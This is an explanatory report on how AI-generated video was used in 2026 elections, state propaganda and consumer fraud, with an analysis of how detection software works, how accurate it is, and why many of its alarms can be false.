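AI ads were still a small part of the campaign. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reports that AdImpact put all campaign ad spending at more than $10 billion in late October. The $137 million in AI ad spending counted by then was about 1.4% of that. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026) gives a lower total of $7 billion, which would make the share about 2%.

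### Real words, invented events and mockery

The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, released the ad in which a synthetic James Talarico recites his old social media posts, according to *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026). Viewers can find the original posts, but the committee chose the voice and facial expressions, which can make a sentence seem smug or sinister.

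His Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, later went further with an ad that shows Talarico at a desk rewriting the Book of Genesis so that God is nonbinary and there are six genders. Axios found that the ad drew on real remarks but altered some wording and removed some context. A notice about AI appears at the bottom of the screen after 20 seconds.

Other ads show events that never took place. In the Republican primary for Kentucky's fourth congressional district, an ad showed the incumbent, Thomas Massie, having dinner with the Democratic congresswomen Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, holding hands with them and checking into a hotel. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* describes a pro-Massie ad that also used AI, in which his challenger, Ed Gallrein, abandons Donald Trump in a foxhole.

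Both ads invent a scene to accuse a Republican of disloyalty. The one about Massie is more misleading because politicians do have dinner together and stay in hotels, whereas nobody will think that Trump and Gallrein fought side by side in a war. Viewers may still have understood the hotel scene as a joke about Massie's politics.

The conservative group Citizens for Sanity used AI ads to openly mock Talarico. In one of the six ads, he wears a dress and sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. Few people probably mistook this for a real recording, but the lyrics still misrepresent him. They list "changing the gender of all your offspring" among his favourite things, although he had said on 8 June that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors.

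Citizens for Sanity paid six figures for the campaign, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). By 22 June, its AI ads had about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook. An impression is one appearance of an ad on a screen, so fewer people than that probably saw the ads, and some of them will have scrolled past.

Democrats made fewer of these ads, but theirs need the same scrutiny. *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) describes a largely AI-generated video, released by the New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer, that shows him boxing Trump. The video exaggerates how hard he fights the president but is unlikely to deceive anyone. Jasmine Crockett, who ran against Talarico in the Texas Democratic primary, used AI to enlarge the crowd in one of her ads. Her ad is more deceptive because it looks like ordinary campaign footage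 and gives voters false information about how popular she is.

Some campaigns use AI to promote their own candidate. Crockett's crowd was one example, and in another, Andrew Cuomo used AI to show himself as a subway conductor, a stockbroker and a window washer when he ran for mayor of New York in 2025. The Washington Examiner reports that campaigns use AI almost exclusively to attack opponents, which may be true of the ads that make the news. Other uses attract less attention. In a sample of 3,333 news articles about AI in US elections, 64% discussed deception and only 9% discussed using AI to run a campaign or reach voters, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026). The Wesleyan team found some of its ads through the news, so its list probably contains too many deceptive ones.

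### Do voters punish the sponsor?

Campaigns were cautious in 2024. For *Promise and Peril*, Jackson and Harper (2025) interviewed 20 political consultants, AI vendors and others around that election and concluded that most misuse did not come from campaigns. According to Tuquero, campaigns held back because they expected the media and the public to react badly.

Polls suggest they were right to worry. In an October 2026 survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that Paxton had taken an unnecessary risk and would probably have done better by just quoting Talarico.

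But people can disapprove of a tactic without turning against whoever uses it. Jungherr and colleagues tested this in three studies with more than 7,600 Americans in 2024. In the first, 1,199 people read short descriptions of ways campaigns use AI. About 72% worried about deepfakes that attack an opponent, and the same share worried about deepfakes that flatter the candidate who makes them. 54% worried even about the use of AI to transcribe recordings.

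In the third study, 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents read about deceptive AI use by either a Democratic or a Republican candidate, or read nothing. Both parties' supporters agreed that deception by their own side broke the rules of fair campaigning, but they did not rate their party significantly lower, and neither did independents or the other party's supporters. Equivalence tests, which check whether a study can rule out a sizeable effect, found no substantial change in any group.

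The participants did become more hostile to AI. In the second study, 38% of those who read about deceptive uses supported a complete stop to AI development, compared with 29% of a control group. The campaign gets any benefit from the deception, while AI developers and other users bear much of the resulting hostility.

This is good evidence that American parties risk little damage to their overall reputation, but it doesn't rule out a smaller penalty. Participants read text instead of watching an ad, and they rated the party rather than the candidate. A Texan could think less of Paxton because of the Genesis ad and still feel the same about Republicans. The studies also took place before AI ads were common, and voters who have since seen dozens of them may have become angrier or stopped caring.

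### Do the ads win votes?

New York University has forecast that AI political ads will do more to mobilise voters and raise money than to change votes. That is plausible for the ad showing Talarico in a dress, which seems designed to amuse people who already dislike him. The university's Center on Tech Policy added in October that people may pay less attention to the ads as they see more of them, according to eNCA.

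However, the Pelosi and Buma deepfakes did the most damage among the politicians' own supporters, so campaign ads might discourage a target's supporters from voting without winning anyone over. But that damage mostly faded within a week, so an ad from March or June would probably have to run again in the autumn.

Election results don't settle the question. Massie lost his primary on 19 May, but both sides had used AI, they and their allies had spent $33 million on the race, and Trump had endorsed Gallrein.

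A randomised test during the campaign could isolate an ad's effect, but outsiders rarely get to run such tests. Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, attribute the uncertainty about 2024 to limited data, gaps in research and poor disclosure of AI in political ads. The ads' sponsors may know more than they publish. According to Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics*, Trump's 2016 campaign seemed to be neglecting data and advertising, and its heavy use of digital ads became clear only afterwards. The most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms might likewise not become known until 2027 or later, and they might not be the videos that were widely noticed.

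### Covert state propaganda

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway the public while hiding who is behind it. Researchers expected generative AI to make such operations more convincing. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report that NBC News covered on 19 November 2025, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found that AI had mainly made them faster and cheaper. They work for Graphika, a company that analyses social media, and examined nine operations. Four of the best documented are:

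| Operation | Who runs it | Main use of AI | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spamouflage | People associated with Chinese law enforcement, according to Meta | Avatar newsreaders and profile pictures | Limited |
| Shadow Play | Not identified, but pro-China | Voiceovers and thumbnails for over 4,500 YouTube videos | 120 million views, 730,000 subscribers |
| Doppelgänger | Linked by Meta and the US Treasury to the Russian government and Russian companies | Content for copies of real news sites | Little beyond existing pro-Kremlin communities |
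| CopyCop | Links to Russian military intelligence | Articles for hundreds of fake news sites | Disputed |

Spamouflage's newsreaders date from 2023, and Graphika concluded that the operators had almost certainly made them with an avatar service from the British company Synthesia. The presenters' lips and bodies moved out of sync, and their scripts had grammatical mistakes. Before the 2024 US election, the operators used one avatar both as the profile picture of an X account and as the narrator of a video about divisive American issues. This made the invented person look more real, but viewers could still easily see that something was wrong.

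Shadow Play's 120 million views average only about 27,000 per video, and Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that the videos failed to attract organic engagement, meaning likes, comments and shares from ordinary users. A view doesn't show how long someone watched, and software can generate views. Even if every viewer had been a real person who watched to the end, the figure would not show whether the videos improved their opinion of China.

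Researchers also disagree about reach. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy say CopyCop's posts got minimal engagement, but note that VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference, thought the operation had already become highly visible. Both could be right, because people can see a claim without reacting to it, and a false story can spread further when politicians or journalists repeat it.

Graphika's finding of low quality has two weaknesses. Researchers can study only the operations they detect, and clumsy ones are easier to detect. The report also predates the 2026 video models, which make fewer of the mistakes that gave Spamouflage away. Leaked documents suggest the Chinese company GoLaxy claims to build profiles of users and tailor messages to them, but Graphika had seen no compelling evidence of a sophisticated campaign on that scale.

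Meta also judged that AI had only a modest effect on the 2024 elections. Anthropic reported that election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of the use of its models, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote. Both companies were assessing risks from their own products, and a small share of use could still include a few harmful campaigns.

### Elections outside the United States

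The CopyCop campaign set up more than 300 websites in 2025, according to the security company Recorded Future (2025). Of these, 94 targeted Germany, and the company exposed them in February, the month of the German federal election. Its researchers think John Mark Dougan very likely ran the sites, with support from Russian military intelligence and a Moscow research centre. The number of sites shows the effort behind the campaign, but not how many Germans read them or whether the campaign affected their votes.

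In two other elections in 2025, deepfakes falsely announced that a candidate had withdrawn. Days before the Irish presidential vote in October, a fake news bulletin in the style of the national broadcaster, RTÉ, showed the candidate Catherine Connolly announcing her withdrawal. It reached tens of thousands of people on Facebook before Meta took it down. In May, on the eve of a city election in Buenos Aires, a deepfake showed the former Argentine president Mauricio Macri saying that his party's leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato, had pulled out and urging people to vote for a rival.

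These fakes only had to convince a candidate's supporters for a day or two that voting for her was pointless, even if their opinion of her stayed the same. Video suits this purpose because, in experiments, it is better at persuading people that something happened than at changing their attitudes. The short period also leaves little time for a correction.

Neither video seems to have decided the result. Connolly won with 63% of the vote. Lospennato came third, but she had already been trailing in the polls. A similar video could matter more in a close race, particularly if it appeared on the morning of the vote.

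### Wartime footage

During the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, social media users posted AI-generated videos that exaggerated Iran's military strength or showed invented damage in Israel. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, found that the three most viewed fakes had more than 100 million views in total. Some of the accounts that spread them seemed to be after followers and advertising money, so wartime AI video that helps one side is not always state propaganda.

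A better-documented case comes from Israel's bombing on 23 June of Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. During the strikes, an account on X posted what looked like security camera footage of an explosion at the prison gate. Several news outlets treated the video as real, but it was probably AI-generated.

The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, traced the video to a network of more than 50 fake accounts that encouraged Iranians to revolt. It concluded that the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a contractor working under close supervision, although it could not identify which one. Some of the network's posts got tens of thousands of views, but engagement from ordinary users appeared limited.

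The video could therefore have used false evidence to convince viewers of something true (that Israel had struck the prison). Its quick release helped it, because fact-checkers had little genuine footage to compare it with. The network also urged people to go to the prison and free the inmates. There is no good evidence that the video led anyone to do so, and the bombing would have influenced people much more than any clip.

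Governments also use AI video openly. In February 2025, during a ceasefire in Gaza, Trump posted a video that showed the territory as a luxury resort with a golden statue of him. He had recently proposed that the United States take over Gaza. The filmmakers behind the video said they made it as satire and did not expect him to share it. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, told Tuquero that the Trump administration's regular use of AI imagery makes the practice seem normal, which may help explain why campaigns that avoided it in 2024 were willing to use it in 2026.

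## How is AI video used to sell and to defraud?

Sellers and criminals both use AI video to show people a messenger they will trust, such as a satisfied customer, a doctor, a celebrity or their own boss. Americans reported losing almost $893 million in 2025 to fraud linked to AI of every kind, including text and cloned voices as well as video. Making a video is now cheap, but sellers and criminals still have to spend a lot to show it to enough people, and much of that money goes to advertising platforms.

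### Customers who never used the product

Shoppers listen to other customers because they have tried the product and, unlike the seller, seem to have no reason to exaggerate. An AI avatar can look like a customer without having tried anything. *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products* (Dupré, 2026) describes TikTok marketing for wellness services, AI companions and apps that track the use of GLP-1s, a class of weight-loss drugs. The AI-generated women's tears suggest a painful personal experience that an avatar cannot have had.

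In the United States, a seller may use an avatar to present a product. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, prohibits testimonials that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product or what they experienced. Mondaq's *Five Stars, Zero Tolerance* explains that the rule applies if the business knew or should have known that the testimonial was false. An avatar may therefore list the ingredients of a skin cream, but it may not pose as a customer whose acne cleared up. A vice-president of the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulator, told MediaPost (*As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice*, 2026) that an avatar "by its very nature cannot have used a product".

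The rule took effect in October 2024, but the FTC took no public action until December 2025, when it sent warning letters to 10 companies without naming them, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation, according to the law firm Benesch (2026).

The best-known recent dispute concerns Medvi, an American company that sells weight-loss drugs online. Mediaweek's *AI could make MEDVi $1b in sales* reports allegations that AI-generated customers and doctors recommended the company on TikTok and Facebook. Its founder, Matthew Gallagher, has said he built the business using AI services, including the video generator Runway. The US Food and Drug Administration sent Medvi a warning letter on 20 February 2026, but for misbranding its drugs, according to Drug Discovery and Development. Gallagher told Business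 Insider that the website named in the letter belonged to a marketer who had used Medvi's name without permission, Moneywise reports. When outside marketers promote a product, it can be hard to tell who made a false testimonial. The allegations do not include a count of customers misled or money lost.

### Invented and borrowed doctors

Most people can't check medical advice, so they rely on signs that the speaker is qualified, such as a white coat. 凤凰网财经's *当“AI神医”涌入社交平台* (2026) quotes a 71-year-old who had seen some obviously fake health videos but thought one with a man in a white coat looked real.

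The best-documented case involves Kilo grupė, a Lithuanian company whose network sells diet apps, supplements and health devices. *The doctors weren't real. The €400 million business was* (Silverman, 2026) reports that seven newsrooms found more than 70 fake doctors and health experts in its marketing. Companies in the network also used real physicians' names and pictures without permission. According to Indicator's *Inside the Kiloverse*, more than 3,000 ads quoted a "Dr. Elizabeth Hartman", who appeared in at least 40 different photos.

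Customers in North America and Europe complained about misleading subscription charges and products that didn't work. Kilo had revenue of €404.3 million in 2025, but nobody knows how much of it came from people who trusted a fake doctor. On 8 December 2026, Lithuania's financial crime agency opened an investigation into fraud and credit fraud, according to BNS's *Teisėsauga pradėjo ikiteisminį tyrimą dėl „Kilo grupės“* (2026). Kilo's managers say they didn't know about the harmful practices and that nobody asked them to approve the marketing.

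The Kilo ads that Silverman describes are still images, and only some of the doctors' photos were AI-generated. The trick therefore works without video, and the case cannot show how much video would add.

Other sellers do use video. The Spanish fact-checker Maldita.es found 25 verified Instagram accounts on which AI-generated "health advisers" had more than 389 million views, 凤凰网财经 reports. The accounts linked to supplements on Amazon and earned a commission on each sale. One adviser, a "Siberian village doctor" called Baba Matryona, promised to reverse high blood pressure completely. Another Instagram persona, Sofía, offered an e-book at half price for 48 hours, but Spain's public broadcaster found that the price had always been €12.99. In a separate investigation, Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) counted 232 Facebook accounts that posted supposed health advice. They had 81.5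 million followers in total, though this counts a person once for each account they follow.

The New York Times found that many such ads target middle-aged and older American women, according to 星島日報's *AI假醫師攻占社群平台* (2026). Pelley (2026) reports in *Deepfake doctors peddling bogus cures are becoming more convincing* that in Canada, advertisers have made deepfakes of well-known doctors, who have no clear way to get the videos taken down. A deepfake of a real doctor may be harder to dismiss than an invented doctor, because a viewer who looks up the name will find a real person with that profession.

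### Celebrities who recommend an investment

The FBI reports that investment fraudsters use "AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities, CEOs, or trusted figures" (quoted in Stone, 2026, *Deepfake Crypto Scams*). A celebrity's face is familiar, and a rich celebrity also seems to know how to make money. Viewers may also assume that someone so famous would not risk their reputation on a fraud.

In March 2025, the Guardian and other news organisations used records leaked to Swedish Television to report that a call centre in Tbilisi, Georgia, had taken about $35 million from more than 6,000 people, many of them British. Deepfake videos and fake news stories drew victims in by showing British celebrities, such as the money expert Martin Lewis, recommending an investment. Staff then spent weeks or months persuading people to pay in more. Georgian prosecutors opened an investigation after the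 reports.

The $35 million covers everyone the call centre defrauded, including people who never saw a deepfake. The callers also helped bring in that money. The video was used to get people to leave their contact details, so that a caller could then answer their objections and build a relationship with them.

### Impersonation on a video call

Software can now replace a caller's face on video while they speak. People often use video calls to check whether a suspicious message is genuine, so a fake face defeats one of their main precautions. Unlike an advertisement, the fake caller can also react to what the victim says.

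In March 2025, a finance director at a multinational company in Singapore received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the company's chief financial officer. The director then joined a Zoom call with what looked like the chief executive and other colleagues, and transferred more than $499,000. The director became suspicious when the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong worked together to recover all the money the director had sent.

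Video-call fraud can also work when the caller seems to be someone the victim knows, rather than an authority figure. In October 2024, Hong Kong police broke up a group that had taken more than $46 million through a fake cryptocurrency platform. According to Stone, the scam began with a text from a woman who said she had added the wrong number, and victims later saw her AI-generated face on video calls. They trusted her because they thought they had got to know her. In 2026, INTERPOL began a public campaign warning that criminals use AI to mimic friends, colleagues and relatives.

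### What the loss figures count

The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first to include a section on AI. It counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, out of 1,008,597, according to PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans 893 million FBI reports for 2025*.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses linked to AI | Share linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
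| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |

*AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* (iTnews) reports that the FBI thinks its AI figures could be too low. Someone who never realises that a video was fake won't mention AI, and many victims never report the crime. The figures may also include some cases where AI was only part of the sales pitch, such as an investment program that supposedly trades using AI. News reports can be just as ambiguous. Love Ballymena's *Victim loses £250,000 after fake AI investment advert builds web of deception* (2026) could describe an advert made with AI or an advert for an investment in AI.

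The average complaint that mentioned AI involved a loss of about $40,000, compared with about $21,000 for all complaints. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-linked losses, and its victims tend to lose large sums with or without AI, so the difference does not show that AI makes fraud more lucrative.

Security companies, which profit from alarm, often publish more dramatic numbers. For example, according to CaraComp's *Celebrity AI Deepfake* (2026), the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase stopped a $4.7 million scam featuring a fake Elon Musk. CaraComp sells face-recognition software, so its account needs confirmation from Coinbase or the police.

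### Cheap to make, expensive to show

At MAGI-2's price, a usable 30-second clip costs about eleven dollars, far less than it costs to reach people with it. Indicator estimates that the Kilo ads in its sample cost between $4.5 million and $7.5 million, and Meta showed them 443 million times in the European Union. If the estimate covers only those showings, each million cost roughly $10,000 to $17,000. Kilo spent €221.5 million on marketing in 2025, about 55% of its revenue.

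Cheaper production mainly lets an advertiser make more versions of an ad and replace any that a platform removes. One ad promising to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days ran in more than 2,000 versions on Meta's platforms, according to a lawsuit described in *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026). The lawsuit does not depend on AI having made those versions, and simple software could have produced many of them. But making 2,000 versions of a video would once have been far too expensive for most fraudsters.

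Accounts also cost money, although prices vary widely. According to the Rhode Island complaint, a banned advertiser can return as soon as it has a new email address or phone number. An account with an audience is worth more, and 凤凰网财经 cites an estimate that an AI health adviser's Instagram account could sell for €26,000.

Fraudsters also need somewhere to receive the money, which gives banks and police a chance to stop them. Since 2024, the FBI has contacted more than 8,000 people who were being defrauded in cryptocurrency investment schemes. It says this reduced losses by more than $500 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. That figure must be an estimate, because nobody knows how much more the victims would have paid. Contacting victims works whether the fraud began with a deepfake or a text message.

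### What Meta earns from fraudulent ads

In late 2024, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about $16 billion that year, around 10% of its revenue. The figure comes from internal documents obtained by Reuters, whose investigation is reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. The estimate covers ads for illegal casinos and banned medical products as well as fraud. Meta called it "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true number was lower, but declined to give it.

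Another document gives a narrower, more useful figure of about $7 billion in annual revenue from "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud. Meta estimated that it showed users 15 billion of these ads a day, so the revenue was about $1,300 per million showings. That is much less than the Kilo estimate, perhaps because the Meta figure is a worldwide average, but still more than a hundred times the cost of making a clip. None of the documents' totals separates AI video from text, pictures or ordinary footage.

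Meta's systems estimate how likely each advertiser is to be committing fraud. According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser automatically only if the estimated probability was at least 95%. Suspicious advertisers below that threshold had to pay more to win the auctions that decide which ads people see. Meta says this was meant to make them less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. But the policy also increased what Meta earned from each suspected scam ad it showed.

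The best evidence that a platform can do more is Meta's own work on ads from China. In 2024, a specialist team cut scams and other banned content from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese ad revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Meta says the team was always temporary and that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. It also says that user reports of scam ads fell by 58% over 18 months and that it removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025.

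Rhode Island sued Meta on 22 October 2026, alleging that it profited from scam ads and that its AI advertising tools sometimes helped scammers make them. Three users who lost money in cryptocurrency schemes had sued Meta in September, according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026). In another case, Meta argued that its terms of service do not promise the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users, MediaPost reports in *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026). The courts have not yet decided how much responsibility Meta bears.

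### What honest users gain

Small sellers benefit most clearly from lower production costs, because many of them could not otherwise afford a video. The Indian retailer's personalised AI videos got more clicks than its personalised images, which is some evidence that a video is worth having. But small sellers still have to pay to get their videos seen, and may now compete for attention with thousands of other shops that have videos.

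AI translation lets a speaker address people in languages the speaker does not know. In 2019, David Beckham appeared in a malaria campaign that used AI, with his consent, to make him seem to speak nine languages. YouTube reported in September 2025 that creators who added soundtracks in other languages got over 25% of their watch time from views in those languages. The figure is YouTube's own and includes human dubbing, so it is better evidence of demand for translation than of the quality of AI dubbing.

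Health agencies could use the same methods to explain an outbreak quickly in many languages. In the experiment with a film about viruses, viewers learned as much from a synthetic presenter as from the real one, which suggests that people would learn from such videos. The researchers tested only what viewers knew afterwards, so it is still unclear whether such a video would persuade anyone to get vaccinated.

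## Can software or built-in marks show that a video was made by AI?

Software recognises many AI-generated videos, but it often does worse on clips from generators missing from its training data, and it wrongly flags some authentic footage. A mark that the generator added is stronger evidence, but many AI videos never had one or lose it before anyone checks.

An editor who receives the fake news bulletin in which Catherine Connolly pulls out of the Irish presidential election could run it through a detector, which infers a video's origin from the picture and sound, or check the file for a mark left by an AI generator. Calling Connolly's campaign would show that she was still running, but not who or what made the clip.

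### What detectors look for

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Video*, reviewed 195 papers and sorted detection methods into four layers.

| Layer | What the software examines | Possible sign in a fake bulletin |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic cues | Traces in the pixels | A faint, regular grid |
| Space and time | Changes from frame to frame | An earring that changes shape as the newsreader turns |
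| Agreement between media | Picture, sound and text together | Lips that stay open on a "b" |
| World knowledge | The event itself | No record that the broadcaster aired the bulletin |

Intrinsic cues are by-products of the way models make video. Wan's decoder, for example, turns each point of the compressed latent into a block of 8 by 8 pixels, and repeating this across the frame can leave a regular pattern. A Fourier transform, which breaks a picture into ripples of different widths, can reveal the pattern even if viewers can't see it. The decoder also makes about four frames from each time step in the latent, so it may leave a pattern that repeats over time. *VAE Rhythm* (2026) uses traces that decoding leaves over time.

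Another method measures how sharply the picture changes from point to point and counts how often each digit comes first in the measurements. Many natural sets of numbers follow Benford's law, under which about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Generators tend to weaken sharp changes in the picture, which can shift these proportions. *A Generalizable and Explainable Framework for Synthetic Video Detection* (2026) uses first-digit statistics and found that each generator differed from real footage in its own way. A detector trained to recognize Kling videos may therefore miss Seedance videos.

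Motion can also be too smooth. If f is any measurement of a frame, such as the position of a hand, its acceleration at frame t is roughly

aₜ = fₜ₊₁ − 2fₜ + fₜ₋₁

*MTOR* (2026) treats over-regular motion as a sign of AI. For example, a hand at positions 10, 12, 14 and 16 in successive frames has no acceleration. A hand at 10, 13, 14 and 18 has accelerations of −2 and 3, which is closer to the unevenness of real movement. D3, a detector from 2025, also uses second-order features, meaning changes in the rate of change. *Video as Natural Augmentation* (2026) groups D3 with methods that look for violations of physical laws.

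Some violations of physics are easier to describe in words than in formulas. *GenVideoLens* (2026) lists 15 kinds of cue, some visible in a single frame and others only over time. They include faults in contact, occlusion and reflection, such as a hand that passes through a cup or a mirror that shows the wrong room.

Software can compare picture and sound by checking whether the lips close when the speaker says "p", "b" or "m". But developers use similar checks to improve their models, as Kandinsky Lab did when it selected its training clips. Developers can train models to avoid faults they can measure, so this clue will probably keep getting weaker.

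Because pixel-level faults are disappearing, Hou and colleagues want the field to move towards the fourth layer, checking whether a video's events, people and physical processes fit real-world facts. This would work well on the Connolly bulletin, but it tests whether the content is accurate, not whether AI made the video. Israel did bomb Evin Prison, so the probably AI-generated explosion at the prison gate could pass a check on the event. A scene from a filmed drama would fail, although a camera recorded it. Someone deciding whether to believe a claim needs the factual check, but enforcing a rule about AI labels requires knowing how the video was made.

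Many newer detectors use language models that accept video, because these can explain their verdicts. *Video as Natural Augmentation* warns that such models invent details, cost a lot to run and may overlook subtle traces, since they were trained mainly to recognise what a picture shows. *Verus-Insight* (2026) splits the work into deciding what to inspect, checking whether the evidence is there, and combining the findings. Human reviewers marked where and when they saw faults, so the researchers could test the explanations as well as the verdicts. They found that spotting faults and identifying the source are related but distinct tasks, so a detector can reach the right verdict for a bad reason.

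### How detectors do on new generators

Researchers often score detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random AI video as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

Software detectors vary widely in how well they identify AI-generated video. *EA-Swin* (2026) presents a detector with near-perfect scores, while *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports near-chance scores for three general video classifiers. *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) describes a detector that combines image, frequency and motion cues, with some scores near perfect and others near chance.

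| Detector | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EA-Swin | Generators in its training data | 98.7% accuracy |
| EA-Swin | Other generators | 97.4% accuracy |
| First-digit statistics | Standard collection | AUC 0.976 |
| First-digit statistics | Newest generators | AUC 0.939 |
| Combined cues | A generator missing from its training data | 86% accuracy |
| Combined cues | Stable Video Diffusion, image-to-video | 36.6% accuracy |
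| D3, tested by EA-Swin's developers | Recent generators, including Veo 3 and Sora 2 | About 51% accuracy |
| Three general video classifiers | Mostly commercial generators | AUC 0.52 to 0.57 |

EA-Swin's strong figures come from its own developers, and generators missing from the training data may still resemble those in it, so the detector may be further from solving the problem than the figures suggest. D3 gives reason for caution. Its developers presented it at a conference in October 2025, and by February 2026 *EA-Swin* had reported that D3 did little better than chance.

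The fall in AUC from 0.976 to 0.939 means that the detector ranked about two and a half times as many pairs the wrong way round, 6.1% instead of 2.4%.

Some of the general classifiers did much worse than guessing on particular generators. TSM, for example, had an AUC of 0.29 on clips from CausVid, so given a real clip and a CausVid clip, it rated the real one as more suspicious about 71% of the time. This is unlikely to be luck, and the classifier may have learned a cue, such as sharpness, that happened to be reversed in CausVid's clips.

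The combined detector was wrong about nearly two-thirds of the image-to-video clips. These clips start from a picture that may be a real photograph, so their opening frames may contain few traces of AI. The paper also says that accuracy on Sora, Veo and Jimeng needs significant improvement.

*CoCoVideo* (2026) points out that most research of this kind trains and tests detectors only on the researchers' own collection of videos, which can hide how badly the detectors do on other videos. It tests detectors on five outside collections, but two of these contain only fake videos. A program that called every video fake would score 100% on both, so they cannot show how often a detector wrongly flags real footage as fake.

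### Compressed and partly edited clips

Platforms compress uploaded videos, which discards fine detail that viewers hardly notice but that contains many traces of AI generation. Compression can also skew a detector's training. If the real examples come from a video site and the AI examples come straight from a generator, the detector may learn to tell them apart by compression instead of by signs of AI.

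*Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026) looks for signs of AI generation in the compressed video data. To save space, compressed files often store how blocks of the picture move instead of storing each frame in full. Software can read these movements without first rebuilding every frame, which makes it more practical to check large numbers of uploads quickly.

Partly edited footage is also hard to detect because most of the picture may be genuine. If lip-syncing software redraws only a mouth 100 pixels wide and 60 high in a 720p frame, it changes about 0.65% of the picture. A detector that averages its evidence over the whole frame will then mostly measure a genuine recording.

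Examining small regions separately helps a detector, but also gives it more chances to be wrong. If it checks 150 regions per frame and wrongly flags each one 0.1% of the time, it will flag about 14% of entirely real frames, assuming the errors are independent. A yes-or-no verdict is also a poor fit for a clip in which AI made the mouth and a camera recorded everything else.

### Why half the alarms can be false

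The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common AI video is, as it does with viewers' own judgements. Suppose a platform checks a million uploads, 5% of them made by AI, with a detector that is right 95% of the time on both AI-made and other videos.

| | AI-made | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged as AI | 47,500 | 47,500 | 95,000 |
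| Not flagged | 2,500 | 902,500 | 905,000 |

Half the alarms are false. The general formula is

share of alarms that are correct = p·s / [p·s + (1 − p)·e]

where p is the share of uploads made by AI, s is the share of AI videos that the detector catches, and e is the share of real videos that it wrongly flags.

EA-Swin would do better. It caught 96.5% of the AI clips from generators it wasn't trained on, and if its test used equal numbers of real and AI clips, it wrongly flagged about 1.7% of the real ones. At those rates, it would flag about 48,000 AI videos and 16,000 real ones in the same million uploads, so a quarter of the videos it flagged would be real.

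A platform could run a second detector on everything the first one flagged. If the second was also right 95% of the time and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, 95% of the videos flagged by both would be AI-generated. But detectors that rely on similar cues will often make the same mistakes.

The editor with the Connolly bulletin has more reason to trust an alarm than the platform does, because the clip is already suspicious. If half of such clips are fake, an alarm from the 95% detector is right 95% of the time. Detectors are therefore more useful for examining a doubtful clip than for scanning everything people upload.

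Public tools for still images can be much less accurate. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, tested five leading detectors for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Across all five, the tools labeled authentic images as AI-generated 13.33% of the time, and one did so 40% of the time. A video detector with the 13.33% error rate would wrongly flag about 127,000 of the real uploads in the example. Such false alarms could also add to the liar's dividend.

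### Asking a chatbot

Many people who doubt a clip will ask a chatbot about it. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, tested how well this works. Its researchers used AI tools to make fake election material, including a picture of someone stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a scene of a raid on a voter registration drive. They gave the material to chatbots and asked whether it was authentic.

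Most of the chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. Lawrence Norden, a co-author of the study, called the chatbots "uniformly bad" at the task in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. Some chatbots credited invented pictures to real people or linked them to real events.

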